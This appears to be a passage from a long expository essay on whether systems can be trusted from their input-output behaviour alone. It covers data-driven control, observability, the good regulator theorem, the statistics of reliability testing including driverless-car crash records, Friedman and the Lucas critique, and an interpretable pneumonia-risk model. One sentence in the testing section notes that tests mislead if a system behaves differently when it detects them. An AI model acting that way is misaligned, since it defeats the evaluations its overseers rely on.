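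The lemma also assumes exact readings. Suppose the engineer lets the output fall for one more step with no input, from 0.5 to 0.25, but his meter reads 0.26. If he subtracts half of the earlier fall from this one, he gets an output that goes from 0 to 0.01. Multiplying by 100 gives a jump from 0 to 1 with no input, which is nonsense, although he has followed the method correctly. Practical versions therefore need a statistical way to choose the weights.

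Later work has relaxed several of the conditions. Yu, Talebi and colleagues (2021) proved in *On Controllability and Persistency of Excitation in Data-Driven Control* that the method can work for some systems that are not controllable, and that it sometimes needs much less data. Other versions, many of which *A new perspective on Willems' fundamental lemma* (2025) cites, cover systems with random disturbances, systems that run in continuous time and some nonlinear systems. One group of nonlinear systems becomes linear when the engineer adds suitable variables. For example, if x(next) = 0.5x and z(next) = 0.3z + x², the engineer can add the variable w = x². Then w(next) = 0.25w and z(next) = 0.3z + w, so all the rules are linear.

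The survey *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) still presents the original lemma for linear systems and treats the wider versions as extensions, which replace linearity with another assumption about how the system works. An engineer who knows nothing about a system cannot tell from a finite record whether any of the assumptions holds.

### A danger the output does not show

Even a complete and exact record of inputs and outputs can miss something that will destroy the system. Take a plant with two state variables,

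x₁′ = −x₁ + u
x₂′ = x₂
y = x₁,

where the prime stands for the rate of change per second. The output y is x₁ alone. With no input it shrinks towards zero, and it responds smoothly to any input, so the plant looks stable in every test. Meanwhile x₂ grows in proportion to itself. If it starts at 0.001, then after ten seconds it is 0.001 × e¹⁰, or about 22, and after twenty it is about 485,000.

Suppose x₁ is the pressure in a vessel, measured from its normal value, and x₂ is the length in millimetres of a crack in the wall. The crack grows from a thousandth of a millimetre to more than two centimetres while the pressure gauge shows nothing wrong. The gauge will reveal the crack only when the vessel bursts, which the equations do not cover.

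The engineer Rudolf Kalman worked out the general theory around 1960. He called a system observable if its inputs and outputs over time determine its state. In this example x₂ is not observable, because it never affects y. The system is not controllable either, because u never affects x₂. Kalman showed that the relation between a linear system's inputs and outputs depends only on the part that is both controllable and observable, which here is x₁. A longer experiment would not reveal x₂, and neither would the extended lemma of Yu and colleagues. The lemma can correctly predict y for some uncontrollable systems, but the records it uses contain no information about x₂.

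The plant is still unsafe even if x₂ is added to the reading. Suppose the gauge shows y = x₁ + x₂, and a controller keeps y at zero. To do this, it must keep x₁ equal to −x₂, which takes an input of u = −2x₂. After ten seconds x₁ is about −22 and x₂ about 22, so the gauge still reads zero, but the input has reached −44 and is doubling every 0.7 seconds. An operator who watched only the gauge would miss the danger, but could notice it by also watching the input.

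Once engineers know such a variable exists, they can add an instrument to measure it or change the design so that it cannot grow. But to discover it, they have to inspect the vessel or know how vessels of that kind fail.

### Does every good controller contain a model?

Everything so far suggests that a controller can work with very little knowledge of its plant. A well-known theorem seems to contradict this. Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby wrote in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970) that their result changed model-making "from optional to compulsory". They thought a designer should therefore begin by building a model, and that the brain must learn by forming models of its surroundings.

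The theorem concerns a set S of events in the system, a set R of the regulator's responses and a set Z of outcomes. Each pair of an event and a response leads to one outcome. In a heated and cooled building, S could be cold, mild or hot weather, R could be heating, doing nothing or cooling, and Z the temperature indoors. Conant and Ashby measured success by the entropy of the outcomes,

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z),

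which is small when the same outcome nearly always occurs. Two equally common outcomes have an entropy of 1 bit, if the logarithm is to base 2. If one of them is three times as common as the other, the entropy is 0.81 bits.

To prove this, suppose that in cold weather the regulator sometimes heats the building and sometimes does nothing, with different resulting temperatures. By choosing one response more often and the other less, the designer can make the outcomes more unequal in frequency and so reduce their entropy. A regulator that minimizes this entropy therefore never mixes responses that lead to different outcomes for the same event. If it mixes responses that lead to the same outcome, the designer can keep one and drop the others without changing the result. This leaves a fixed rule, R = h(S), with one response for each event.

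Conant and Ashby called the regulator a model of the system because its actions are the system's events "as seen through a mapping h". But the mapping can send several events to the same response. If one heating setting suited all weather, a switch stuck at that setting would satisfy the theorem. Low entropy also does not mean a good result in the ordinary sense, since a system that holds a house at exactly 5°C all winter has zero entropy.

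The theorem also does not cover every good regulator. Conant and Ashby noted that some regulators may be just as successful without being models, though these would be "unnecessarily complex". *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026) adds that the original theorem assumes perfect knowledge of the system's state and no randomness in the mappings. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* removes the assumption that the event and the response completely determine the outcome.

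Before stating their theorem in the 1970 paper, Conant and Ashby listed several ways in which one machine could count as a copy of another. Some require the internal states to correspond, but the one they called the "Black Box" case does not. They wrote that the relation in their theorem was essentially the Black Box one. So even by their own account, a good regulator need not resemble the inside of the system it regulates.

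Many readers have taken the title to mean more than this. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, John Wentworth suggested it might be the most misleading title and summary he had ever seen on a mathematics paper, because people who make models usually try to reconstruct a system's variables. In *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, Thobani (2024) argues that the definition of a model is so loose that it applies to systems that do not use a model. He would require a model to make predictions that represent variables in the system and that a controller can use to guide its behaviour. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) objects on more practical grounds that the theorem's premises are very unlikely to hold in real settings.

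Some work still accepts the stronger reading. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) rejects using the theorem as evidence that machines are conscious, but accepts that it proves regulation requires an internal model. It gives the example of a thermostat, which it says contains a model of the room's temperature. If a thermostat qualifies, the word "model" implies very little about what a controller has to know.

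### What has to be inside the controller

The internal model principle, which the control theorists Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham published in 1975 and 1976, is more specific than Conant and Ashby's theorem. Under the principle's assumptions, a controller that regulates perfectly against a whole class of disturbances must contain a copy of the process that generates them. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) discusses the two results together.

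Automatic reset is the simplest case. A controller without it left Ziegler and Nichols's pen 0.56 inches off target after a lasting change of load. With reset, the controller can hold the valve in its new position even when the error is zero, so it can cancel a constant disturbance with a constant signal. To cancel a steady 50-cycle hum completely, a controller would need a part that can oscillate at 50 cycles a second. In both cases the controller contains a copy of the disturbance but doesn't need a copy of the plant's valves, pipes and vessels.

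Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, proved a result that covers every regulator, including those Conant and Ashby had to leave out. In their setup, an observer labels some of the combined states of a regulator and its surroundings as good. The regulator succeeds if there is a group of good states that the pair never leaves once inside it.

A thermostat meant to keep a room between 19°C and 25°C might turn the heater on at 20°C or below and off at 24°C or above. Suppose that between checks the temperature rises by at most one degree with the heater on and falls by at most one degree with it off. If the heater is on and the room is between 19 and 24 degrees, or the heater is off and the room is between 20 and 25, one of these will still be true at the next check. An observer can therefore treat "on" as a belief that the room is between 19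 and 24 degrees and "off" as a belief that it is between 20 and 25, and this belief changes correctly as the thermostat switches. Virgo and colleagues proved that such an interpretation is possible exactly when a regulator succeeds.

The interpretation depends partly on the observer, and it may be trivial. A doorstop succeeds at holding a door open, but it has only one state, so the observer can give it only one, unchanging belief, that the door is somewhere in the acceptable range. A detective who eliminates suspects as she gathers evidence has beliefs that change in complicated ways. The theorem covers both, which is why Virgo and colleagues do not share Conant and Ashby's conclusion that designers must start with a model.

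### Behaviour or mechanism

A better model often lets a controller act before an error appears. Conant and Ashby gave the example of a cow. When its blood cools, part of its brain increases heat production, which is ordinary feedback. But when researchers blow ice-cold air past the cow, its blood gets warmer without cooling first, because nerves in the skin have already detected the cold. A controller that detects the cause of an error can in principle prevent the error altogether, whereas feedback can correct it only after it has begun.

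To do this, the controller must in effect use a rule about what cold skin leads to. That rule is still a model of behaviour, which predicts outputs from inputs but is not meant to describe the internals. The equation with a and b, the pieces of record in the fundamental lemma and the pen's S-shaped curve are also models of behaviour, and they are enough to control the systems they describe. A model of mechanism, which identifies the parts that produce the behaviour, is more useful for deciding whether those descriptions are reliable. It can supply the limit on the number of state variables, reveal a growing crack that no gauge measures, and indicate which loads to test. Even a model of mechanism may not be enough in economics, where people can respond to a policy by changing the behaviour it was designed around.

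Ziegler and Nichols's advice about changes of load shows how engineers can use the two kinds of model together. Tests could show that a plant needed different controller settings at different loads. Ziegler and Nichols traced this to the strength of the plant's response to its valve, which usually changed with load while the delay stayed about the same. An engineer who knows this can fit a valve shaped to offset the change, so that the response stays constant and the same settings work at every load. They also noted that for some equipment a designer could calculate the approximate S-shaped curve, and choose the controller's settings, before the plant was built. At that stage there are no inputs and outputs to record, so the designer has to work from the mechanism.

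## How much testing justifies trust in a sealed system?

Someone watching a system can correct errors as they appear, but someone who trusts it to run unwatched needs to know in advance how often it will fail. If the system is a black box, the only evidence is its performance so far. After n tests without a failure, a tester can claim that it fails at most about 3 times in n. That is enough for many machines, but not for one that must fail less than once in a billion hours, because nobody can test it for that long.

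### Three divided by the number of tests

Suppose a box fails each test with probability p, independently of the other tests. The chance that it passes n tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. A box that fails one test in 100 on average has only a 4.9 per cent chance of passing 300 in a row. A tester who sees 300 straight successes therefore has good reason to think the failure rate is below 1 per cent.

Statisticians usually set the upper limit at the failure rate that would give such a clean record a 5 per cent chance:

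(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. For 3,000 successes, the limit is 0.000998, which supports a claim of at most one failure in a thousand. A hundred slices of toast without a fire support only the claim that the toaster starts a fire at most 3 times in 100. The navy would have had to fire 3 million shells to check the proximity fuse's limit of one muzzle burst in a million rounds this way.

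If one test fails, the tester needs more tests to support the same claim. The chance of seeing at most one failure in n tests is about e^(−np)(1 + np), where p is the chance of failure on each test. This drops to 5 per cent when np reaches 4.74, so the tester needs about 4,740 tests, instead of 3,000, to claim a failure rate of at most one in a thousand.

The 95 per cent confidence means that a box with a failure rate above the limit would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of passing. It does not mean that this box has a 95 per cent chance of being good enough. If 99 of every 100 boxes a factory makes are bad, most of the boxes that pass may still be bad.

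### A billion hours

For a system in continuous use, the tester counts hours instead of tests. A common requirement for civil airliners is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this is not excessive, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft with a system that only just met it would still have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. But to demonstrate that a system meets the requirement, a tester would need to run it for about 3 billion hours, or some 342,000 years, without a failure.

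Testing many copies at once shortens the wait for a failure. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Someone testing one copy would wait, on average, more than 1.1 million years for the first failure. With ten copies the wait is about 114,000 years, and with 10,000 copies it is 114 years. They add that such systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies.

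Programmers also repair faults as they find them, and statistical models can estimate from the falling failure rate how reliable the program has become. But the easily triggered faults tend to appear first, so later faults take longer to find, and repairing them improves the program less. Littlewood and Strigini report that by its 40th failure, a command and control system had run in testing for 22 times the estimated mean time to its next failure, and by its 130th, for 70 times. In data from some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

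Butler and Finelli extrapolated one such trend to the reliability that a flight-control program would need. Six repairs had already reduced the failure rate of the program they used from 98 per cent of inputs to fewer than one in a thousand. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 faults, and finding the last would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by asking what an observer should believe after a clean test. For an observer with no useful prior beliefs, they calculated that a system which has run for t₀ hours without failing will run for another t hours with probability

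t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without failure, the system has an even chance of lasting another 1,000, but only about one chance in 1,000 of lasting another million. In one example, an observer who gives the system an even chance of lasting a million hours after this test must have started with a probability of 46 per cent, so the test raised it by only four percentage points.

### Faster tests and spare versions

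Some programs can process a day's inputs in a fraction of a second. If a program receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli calculate that testing for their one-in-a-billion requirement would take about 1.3 years. A flight-control program receives at least ten inputs a second, so testers can skip little idle time. Someone also has to check whether each answer was right, which can take longer than running the program.

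Speeding up a test also assumes that the skipped time doesn't matter, which may be wrong if a part slowly overheats or a memory gradually fills. Mechanical engineers have another way to save time: testing under conditions harsher than normal use. A beam that holds ten tons should hold five. This inference rarely works for software, which usually fails because of a particular combination of events rather than too much of one thing. The keypad lock, for example, opens for one code in a million, and pressing the keys harder does not make it more likely to open.

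Redundancy looks more promising. Three teams write separate versions of a program, and the system follows the majority. Suppose each version fails once in a million runs. To support that figure, a tester needs about 3 million failure-free runs of each version, which take five weeks at one a second. If the versions fail independently, two or more will fail together with probability

3p² = 3 × (10⁻⁶)² = 3 × 10⁻¹² per run,

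or about one chance in 100 million per hour. Everything depends on the word "independently". Without that assumption, Butler and Finelli calculate, the chance of failure in an hour could be anything from zero to about one in 100.

In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently. They ran 27 versions on a million inputs and found that versions failed together much more often than they would have if the assumption were true. Other researchers found the same. One reason is that programmers make similar mistakes. Another is that some inputs are harder than others. Suppose one input in 1,000 is hard, and each version fails on a random half of the hard inputs and on no others. Each version then fails once in 2,000 runs. If failures were independent, two versions would fail together once in 4 million runs, but they do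 so once in 4,000.

The experiments did find that redundancy makes programs more reliable, but it is difficult to show how much more. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two versions fail together once in 10 million hours. A tester who ran the system for 100 years would have a 92 per cent chance of seeing no joint failure. The tester might then assume that the versions fail independently and conclude that the system was hundreds of times more reliable than it was.

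These arguments do not rule out more modest claims. Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can put a figure on software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Littlewood and Strigini suggest designing a plant so that it never depends on extremely reliable software. They cite British nuclear guidelines that forbid assuming safety software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. About 30,000 successful trials would support that figure, which would take about three weeks at one trial a minute. The plant then needs other protection for when the software fails, and its designers have to consider whether both could fail at once.

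### How far a driverless car would have to drive

Human drivers set a much lower standard than airliners do. American drivers were involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation used this figure to estimate how far driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that they were no more deadly than human drivers. The distance is 3 ÷ (1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover it.

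Showing a moderate improvement takes much longer. Kalra and Paddock estimated that cars 20 per cent safer than human drivers would have to be driven nearly 5 billion miles to demonstrate the difference. Over that distance, human drivers would be involved in about 54 deaths and the driverless cars in about 43. A smaller difference could easily be due to chance.

Knowledge of the design can reduce these distances. Bayes' rule combines an assessor's belief before the tests, the prior probability, with the test results. The full rule needs a prior probability for every possible failure rate, and few engineers could justify so many figures. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only the beliefs they can support. As *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) explains, the assessor considers every prior consistent with those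 beliefs and uses the one that gives the lowest confidence after the tests.

*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) applies the method to Kalra and Paddock's problem and gets 69 million miles, compared with their 275 million. The lower figure applies if an assessor is already 90 per cent sure that the car's death rate is at most a hundredth of the human rate, H. This confidence might come from the car's design, its backup systems and simulations.

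She has said nothing about the other 10 per cent. The most pessimistic choice is to suppose that, if the car isn't as good as she thinks, it is only just worse than a human driver. A much worse car would probably reveal itself sooner. She also supposes that a good car is no better than she has claimed, at exactly H/100. After n miles without a death, the odds that the car is good are

(0.9 ÷ 0.1) × e^(0.99Hn).

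For 95 per cent confidence the odds must be 19 to 1. So e^(0.99Hn) must equal 19/9, and

n = ln(19/9) ÷ (0.99 × 1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 69 million miles.

If she had started out only 50 per cent sure, she would have needed 273 million miles, and if 10 per cent sure, 476 million. If she had started out 95 per cent sure, she would have needed none. She needed fewer miles because of her starting belief, so anyone checking her conclusion has to examine her reasons for that belief, which concern the inside of the car.

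### The driverless-car record

Driverless cars have now covered almost the distance in Kalra and Paddock's first estimate. Waymo, a company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026 in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. It compares its crashes, whoever was at fault, with those of human drivers in the same areas, adjusted for where in each city its cars drive. The rates per million miles are:

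| Crashes with | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| A serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

The first two rows are based on many crashes. Waymo had roughly 180 crashes with an injury, while human drivers would have had about 1,020. In the third row, Waymo had about 3 crashes and human drivers would have had about 58. Three crashes are too few to estimate the rate precisely, but even the top of the 95 per cent range, about 9 crashes, is far below 58.

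Waymo produced these figures about its own cars, but other researchers can check them, because the crash data come from federally required reports and Waymo publishes its data. Waymo's researchers have also published the method in peer-reviewed papers, most recently in 2025, when the cars had driven 56.7 million miles.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, made its own comparison in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The study covered about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024 and counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer of these than human drivers and 81 per cent fewer crashes with injuries. The reduction in reportable crashes ranged from 35 per cent in San Francisco to 76 per cent in Phoenix. The exception was Austin, where the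 rate was 4 per cent higher, but the cars had not driven far there.

According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the IIHS researchers acknowledged as a limitation that driverless cars often travel empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and crashes that set off airbags fell by about as much as crashes with injuries. Critics cited in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that the human average includes old cars and distracted drivers. An insurance study by Swiss Re and Waymo addresses the objection about old cars. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 90 per cent fewer injury claims than drivers of recent cars and 92 per cent fewer than drivers in general.

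The record therefore shows that Waymo's cars have had far fewer injury crashes than the average human driver on ordinary streets in these cities, but not whether they cause fewer deaths. At the 2013 rate, human drivers would be involved in about three deaths over 271 million miles, so even a record with no deaths would fall just short of the 275 million miles required.

Nor is the record free of deaths. According to the Arizona Daily Star's article *Data*, federal reports for the year to May 2026 include one. In September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car and fell, and another car then struck the rider and drove off. If this were the only death in the whole record, the 95 per cent upper limit would be

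4.74 ÷ 271.3 million ≈ 1.75 deaths per 100 million miles,

well above the human rate of 1.09. Leaving the crash out, because another car struck the rider, would bring the limit down only to 1.10. This is a rough comparison, since the human figure is national and includes freeways. Waymo itself does not report deaths separately, because it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result. With one death on the record, it would need about 435 million miles without another to show that it was no worse than human drivers.

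Waymo also has indirect evidence about deaths. Its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software driving in place of the humans. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. An assessor could use this as part of a prior if she had reason to trust the simulation.

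### What every such figure assumes

The formula 3/n assumes that tests are independent. Suppose an assessor is 90 per cent sure that each use of a machine has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of failing. Her only other hypothesis is that it fails all day on one day in 100 and works perfectly on the others. She runs 30,000 tests in a day and sees no failures. This would happen 5 per cent of the time under the first hypothesis and 99 per cent under the second, so her confidence in the first falls from 90 to 31 per cent. Spreading the tests over many days would have helped. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows more generally that when tests may be correlated and other evidence is weak, a long enough run of successes can eventually reduce a conservative assessor's confidence.

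The system must also stay the same throughout testing. Strictly, a tester should start counting again after every repair, because a bad repair can make a program much less reliable. Waymo combines the miles driven by many software versions because each version has too few on its own. Its totals therefore describe the average performance of those versions, and the newest one may be better or worse. Waymo assesses each version separately before releasing it.

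The tests must be a fair sample of the operating conditions. A machine that passes 3,000 tests in dry weather could still fail every time it rains. If one use in 100 is in rain, its overall failure rate would then be one in 100, ten times the limit of one in 1,000 that the tests seemed to set. Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways and includes almost no snow, so it cannot show how safe the cars are on freeways or in snow. Tests can also mislead if the system behaves differently when it detects them.

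Finally, the limit of 3/n assumes that testers notice every failure. If they notice only half, the true limit is about 6/n. In the comparison with human drivers, most of the unreported failures are crashes by human drivers. Federal researchers estimate that police never hear of 32 per cent of injury crashes, and Waymo raises the human rate to allow for this. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles instead of 3.77, and Waymo's rate would still be 74 per cent lower.

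## Does past behaviour still guide us when conditions change?

Past behaviour is still a guide if the change doesn't affect what produced it, but a record of the behaviour may not show what that was. An American toaster that has browned a thousand slices well will burn bread in Europe, because doubling the mains voltage makes its wires give off about four times the heat. The owner could not have learned this from the thousand slices, since he made them all at the same voltage. Applying a pattern outside the range of cases it came from is called extrapolation. Economists extrapolate when they predict the effects of a new government policy, and since the 1950s they have argued about whether they need to know how an economy works to do this well.

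### Friedman's argument

Many economic theories assume that firms choose whatever output brings the most profit, as if their managers knew every cost and could calculate how customers would respond to every price. In the 1940s Richard Lester and other critics surveyed managers and reported that the managers did not think this way. Milton Friedman (1953), in *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, wrote that such surveys were about as useful as asking people in their eighties why they had lived so long.

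Friedman thought economists should judge a theory by whether its predictions are good enough for the purpose, or better than those of its rivals. No theory can be completely realistic, because a completely realistic theory of the wheat market would have to include even the colour of each trader's hair and eyes. A critic who wants a more realistic theory therefore has to decide which details matter. Friedman argued that the only way to decide is to see which details improve the predictions, so the critic also has to test theories by their predictions.

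Friedman's best-known example is an expert billiard player. A theory that assumes the player knows the equations for the paths of the balls will predict his shots well, even though he does not know them, because he would not be an expert if he usually missed. Friedman made a similar case for firms, arguing that those that come nowhere near the greatest possible profit tend to go out of business, however their managers make decisions.

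### Hausman's used car

The philosopher Daniel Hausman (2012), in *Why Look Under the Hood?*, points out that Friedman did not count all of a theory's predictions. He counted only those about the phenomena that the theory was meant to explain, such as prices and output. The theory of the firm also implies something about how managers would answer a survey, and Friedman set that aside. Hausman reconstructs the argument in three steps:

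1. A good theory predicts the phenomena it is meant to explain.
2. So the only test of a theory is whether it predicts those phenomena.
3. So the realism of its assumptions is irrelevant to judging it.

He then applies the same reasoning to buying a used car:

1. A good used car is safe, economical and comfortable to drive.
2. So the only test of a used car is to drive it and see whether it is.
3. So nothing a mechanic finds under the bonnet is relevant to judging it.

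Hardly any buyer would accept the last step. Hausman grants the first, at least roughly, so the mistake must be in the second. The buyer cares about every journey he will make in the car, but a road test covers only a few miles. If he could test the car on all those journeys in advance, he would have no reason to open the bonnet. Since he can't, a mechanic who finds a cracked cooling hose can tell him something that a short drive on a cool day would not. Hausman says such information is most useful when the owner wants to use the car in new circumstances, or when it breaks down.

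### Can Friedman answer?

Friedman regarded a statement of where a theory works as part of the theory, and he expected economists to revise that statement with experience. One of his examples is the formula for a body falling in a vacuum, s = ½gt². It works for a ball dropped from a roof, but fails for a feather or for a ball dropped from an aeroplane at 30,000 feet.

A formula that ignores air resistance can be very inaccurate for long falls. With g at 32 feet per second per second, it gives 2 seconds for a ball to fall 64 feet and 25 seconds for it to fall 10,000 feet. If air resistance limits the ball to 200 feet per second, the falls take 2.02 seconds and about 54 seconds, ignoring the thinner air high up. Someone who had only dropped balls from roofs would have had little reason to expect such an error, but a physicist who knows that air resistance increases with speed could predict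 it before anyone dropped a ball from an aeroplane.

Friedman's example from economics raises the same difficulty. He expected that economists could predict how a tax would affect cigarette prices by treating the manufacturers as perfect competitors, meaning firms that sell identical products and are each too small to influence the price. The same assumption would have led them to the wrong prediction about production under price controls in the Second World War. Costs rose while the legal price stayed fixed, so perfect competitors would have produced fewer cigarettes, but the manufacturers produced many more. Friedman thought they did so mainly to keep their market share and the prestige of their brands, especially because a tax on excess profits shifted much of the cost to the government.

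He added that economists would doubtless have recognised beforehand that the competitive theory was unsuitable for this problem. But to do so, they would have needed to know something about what the firms wanted, which they could not have learned from records of how prices had responded to peacetime taxes.

A defender could reply that knowledge of the parts also comes from observed behaviour. The mechanic worries about a cracked hose because cracked hoses have burst in other cars. Friedman accepted evidence of this kind. He wrote that economists can sometimes test an assumption as a prediction about another class of phenomena. In his view, the result supports the theory indirectly, and how much it does so depends on how closely the two classes are related.

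This is a good defence of the view that all evidence ultimately comes from observation, which Hausman can accept, but it does not show that the realism of assumptions is irrelevant. If an assumption's success elsewhere is evidence for a theory, its failure elsewhere should be evidence against that theory. Friedman's own reason for trusting the theory of the firm, that unprofitable firms close, is also a claim about a mechanism. It gives an economist reason to trust the theory less when a firm has no competitors.

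Melitz (1965), in *Friedman and Machlup on the Significance of Testing Economic Assumptions*, made a related objection. He distinguished the postulates from which economists derive a prediction from their assumptions about the environment in which they test it. If the assumptions about the environment are false, he argued, every test result carries less weight. For example, a buyer who drove the car with an empty boot but assumes it was fully loaded has learned less from the drive than he thinks.

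### When people respond to the policy

People change their plans when they learn what a government intends to do. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas published an influential criticism of how economists used past relationships to choose policies. *The Lucas Critique Revisited* (2013), a post on the economics blog Uneasy Money, summarises it as a warning that a relationship estimated from past data may not persist once policymakers try to exploit it. The idea grew out of an argument about inflation by Edmund Phelps and Milton Friedman.

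Suppose employers and workers agree wages at the start of each year, allowing for the inflation they expect. If prices then rise faster than expected, labour becomes cheap relative to the goods it produces, and firms hire more people. In an invented economy, the unemployment rate might follow the rule

U = 6 − 0.5 × (π − πᵉ),

where π is actual inflation and πᵉ is expected inflation, all in per cent. For 30 years inflation has varied around 2 per cent, and everyone has always expected 2. An economist who records only inflation and unemployment will find a perfectly stable relationship, U = 7 − 0.5π. It implies that 6 per cent inflation would reduce unemployment to 4 per cent, so the government decides to try that.

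| Year | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Unemployment predicted from the record | Actual unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 6 | 2 | 6 | 8 |

The policy works in the first year because people don't expect the higher inflation. By the second year they have allowed for 6 per cent inflation in their wages, and unemployment is back at 6 per cent. To hold unemployment at 4 per cent, the government would need inflation of 10 per cent that year and 14 per cent the next. When it gives up and returns to 2 per cent inflation, unemployment rises to 8 per cent, although in many earlier years 2 per cent inflation went with 6 per cent unemployment.

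Another 30 years of the old record would not have helped, because expectations never changed in it. Adding the previous year's inflation to the equation would not have helped either, since people had expected 2 per cent whatever that figure was. The plant whose operator always followed one rule presented the same problem, because no one could work out from its record what would happen under another rule.

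After some years of varying policy, the economist may notice that people now expect inflation to be the same as last year. He can add this to his equation, which will then work for a while. But suppose that after a year of 6 per cent inflation, a new government promises 2 per cent and everyone believes it. The improved equation predicts unemployment of 8 per cent, but the actual figure is 6, because people no longer base their expectations on last year's inflation.

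### Deeper models can fail too

Lucas and his colleague Thomas Sargent wanted economists to model people's aims, their constraints and how they use information about policy. They hoped these would stay the same when policy changed, so that economists could use them to work out how behaviour would change. In the example, a model in which people listen to credible promises would correctly predict that unemployment stays at 6 per cent.

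However, Grossman, in *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy*, reports that three other economists, Cooley, LeRoy and Raymon, had shown this strategy to be vulnerable to Lucas's own criticism. The difficulty is roughly that the strategy compares policies as if each would last forever, while people who think ahead know that governments change their minds. Suppose they give the promise of 2 per cent inflation only an even chance and otherwise expect 6. Their average expectation is 4 per cent, and if the government keeps its word, unemployment is

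6 − 0.5 × (2 − 4) = 7 per cent.

To predict this, the economist has to know how much people trust the government, which may depend on its past promises. Grossman proposed modelling policymakers' choices as well as the public's, which he thought could allow better forecasts. But a model of policymakers also contains assumptions that may stop being true.

Deeper models also have a mixed record in practice. Around 2000, Arturo Estrella and Jeffrey Fuhrer tested models for stability and found that some with forward-looking expectations were less stable than older ones that used only past values. Keynesian economists, whose models Lucas had criticised, doubted that his argument explained why inflation and unemployment had risen together in the 1970s, and looked for other causes. Lucas's argument shows that a relationship can break down when policy changes, but not how much it will change in a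 particular case. An economist with a crude model that has survived several changes of policy may have good reason to keep using it.

### A model that thought asthma was good for patients

Doctors met a similar problem in the 1990s, when an American research project compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die. The aim was to admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat low-risk ones at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, describes what happened and returns to one of the project's sets of records.

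The most accurate models were neural networks, which adjust a large number of internal weights to fit past cases. One measure of accuracy is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. On one set of records, that chance was 0.86 for the neural network and 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up a weight for each of the patient's features.

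Another program in the project produced rules that people could read, one of which was that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. This was a true pattern in the records. Doctors considered asthmatic patients so vulnerable that they usually sent them straight to intensive care, and the treatment there lowered their death rate below that of other patients. Caruana (2017) adds in a later talk that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner. If a hospital had used the rule to decide whom to send home, it would have denied asthmatic patients the care that produced the pattern.

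Testing on past records could not expose this error, because doctors had treated the patients in those records in the same way. Suppose, with invented figures, that 5 per cent of asthmatic patients die in intensive care and 20 per cent would die at home. A doctor deciding whether to send a patient home needs the second figure. But a model that predicts 5 per cent will look accurate however many past records it is tested on, and a model that predicts 20 per cent will look wrong by a factor of four.

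Both figures can be correct because one is the risk under the usual care and the other is the risk without it. Caruana (2022) points out in another talk that the same pneumonia model can be right for a health insurer, who wants to know what will happen to patients under existing practice, and still need repair before doctors use it to choose treatments.

### What inspection revealed

The project's researchers never found the asthma rule in the neural network itself. They inferred that the network must have learned it, because the simpler program had. They could have corrected this error, for instance by removing asthma from the data, but they rejected the network because they did not know what else it might have learned. It might, for example, have rated pregnant women as low-risk if they too had received extra care. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned that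 asthma lowered risk, but they could see the weight it gave asthma and change it.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a more flexible model that people could still read. It calculates the probability of death p from

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ).

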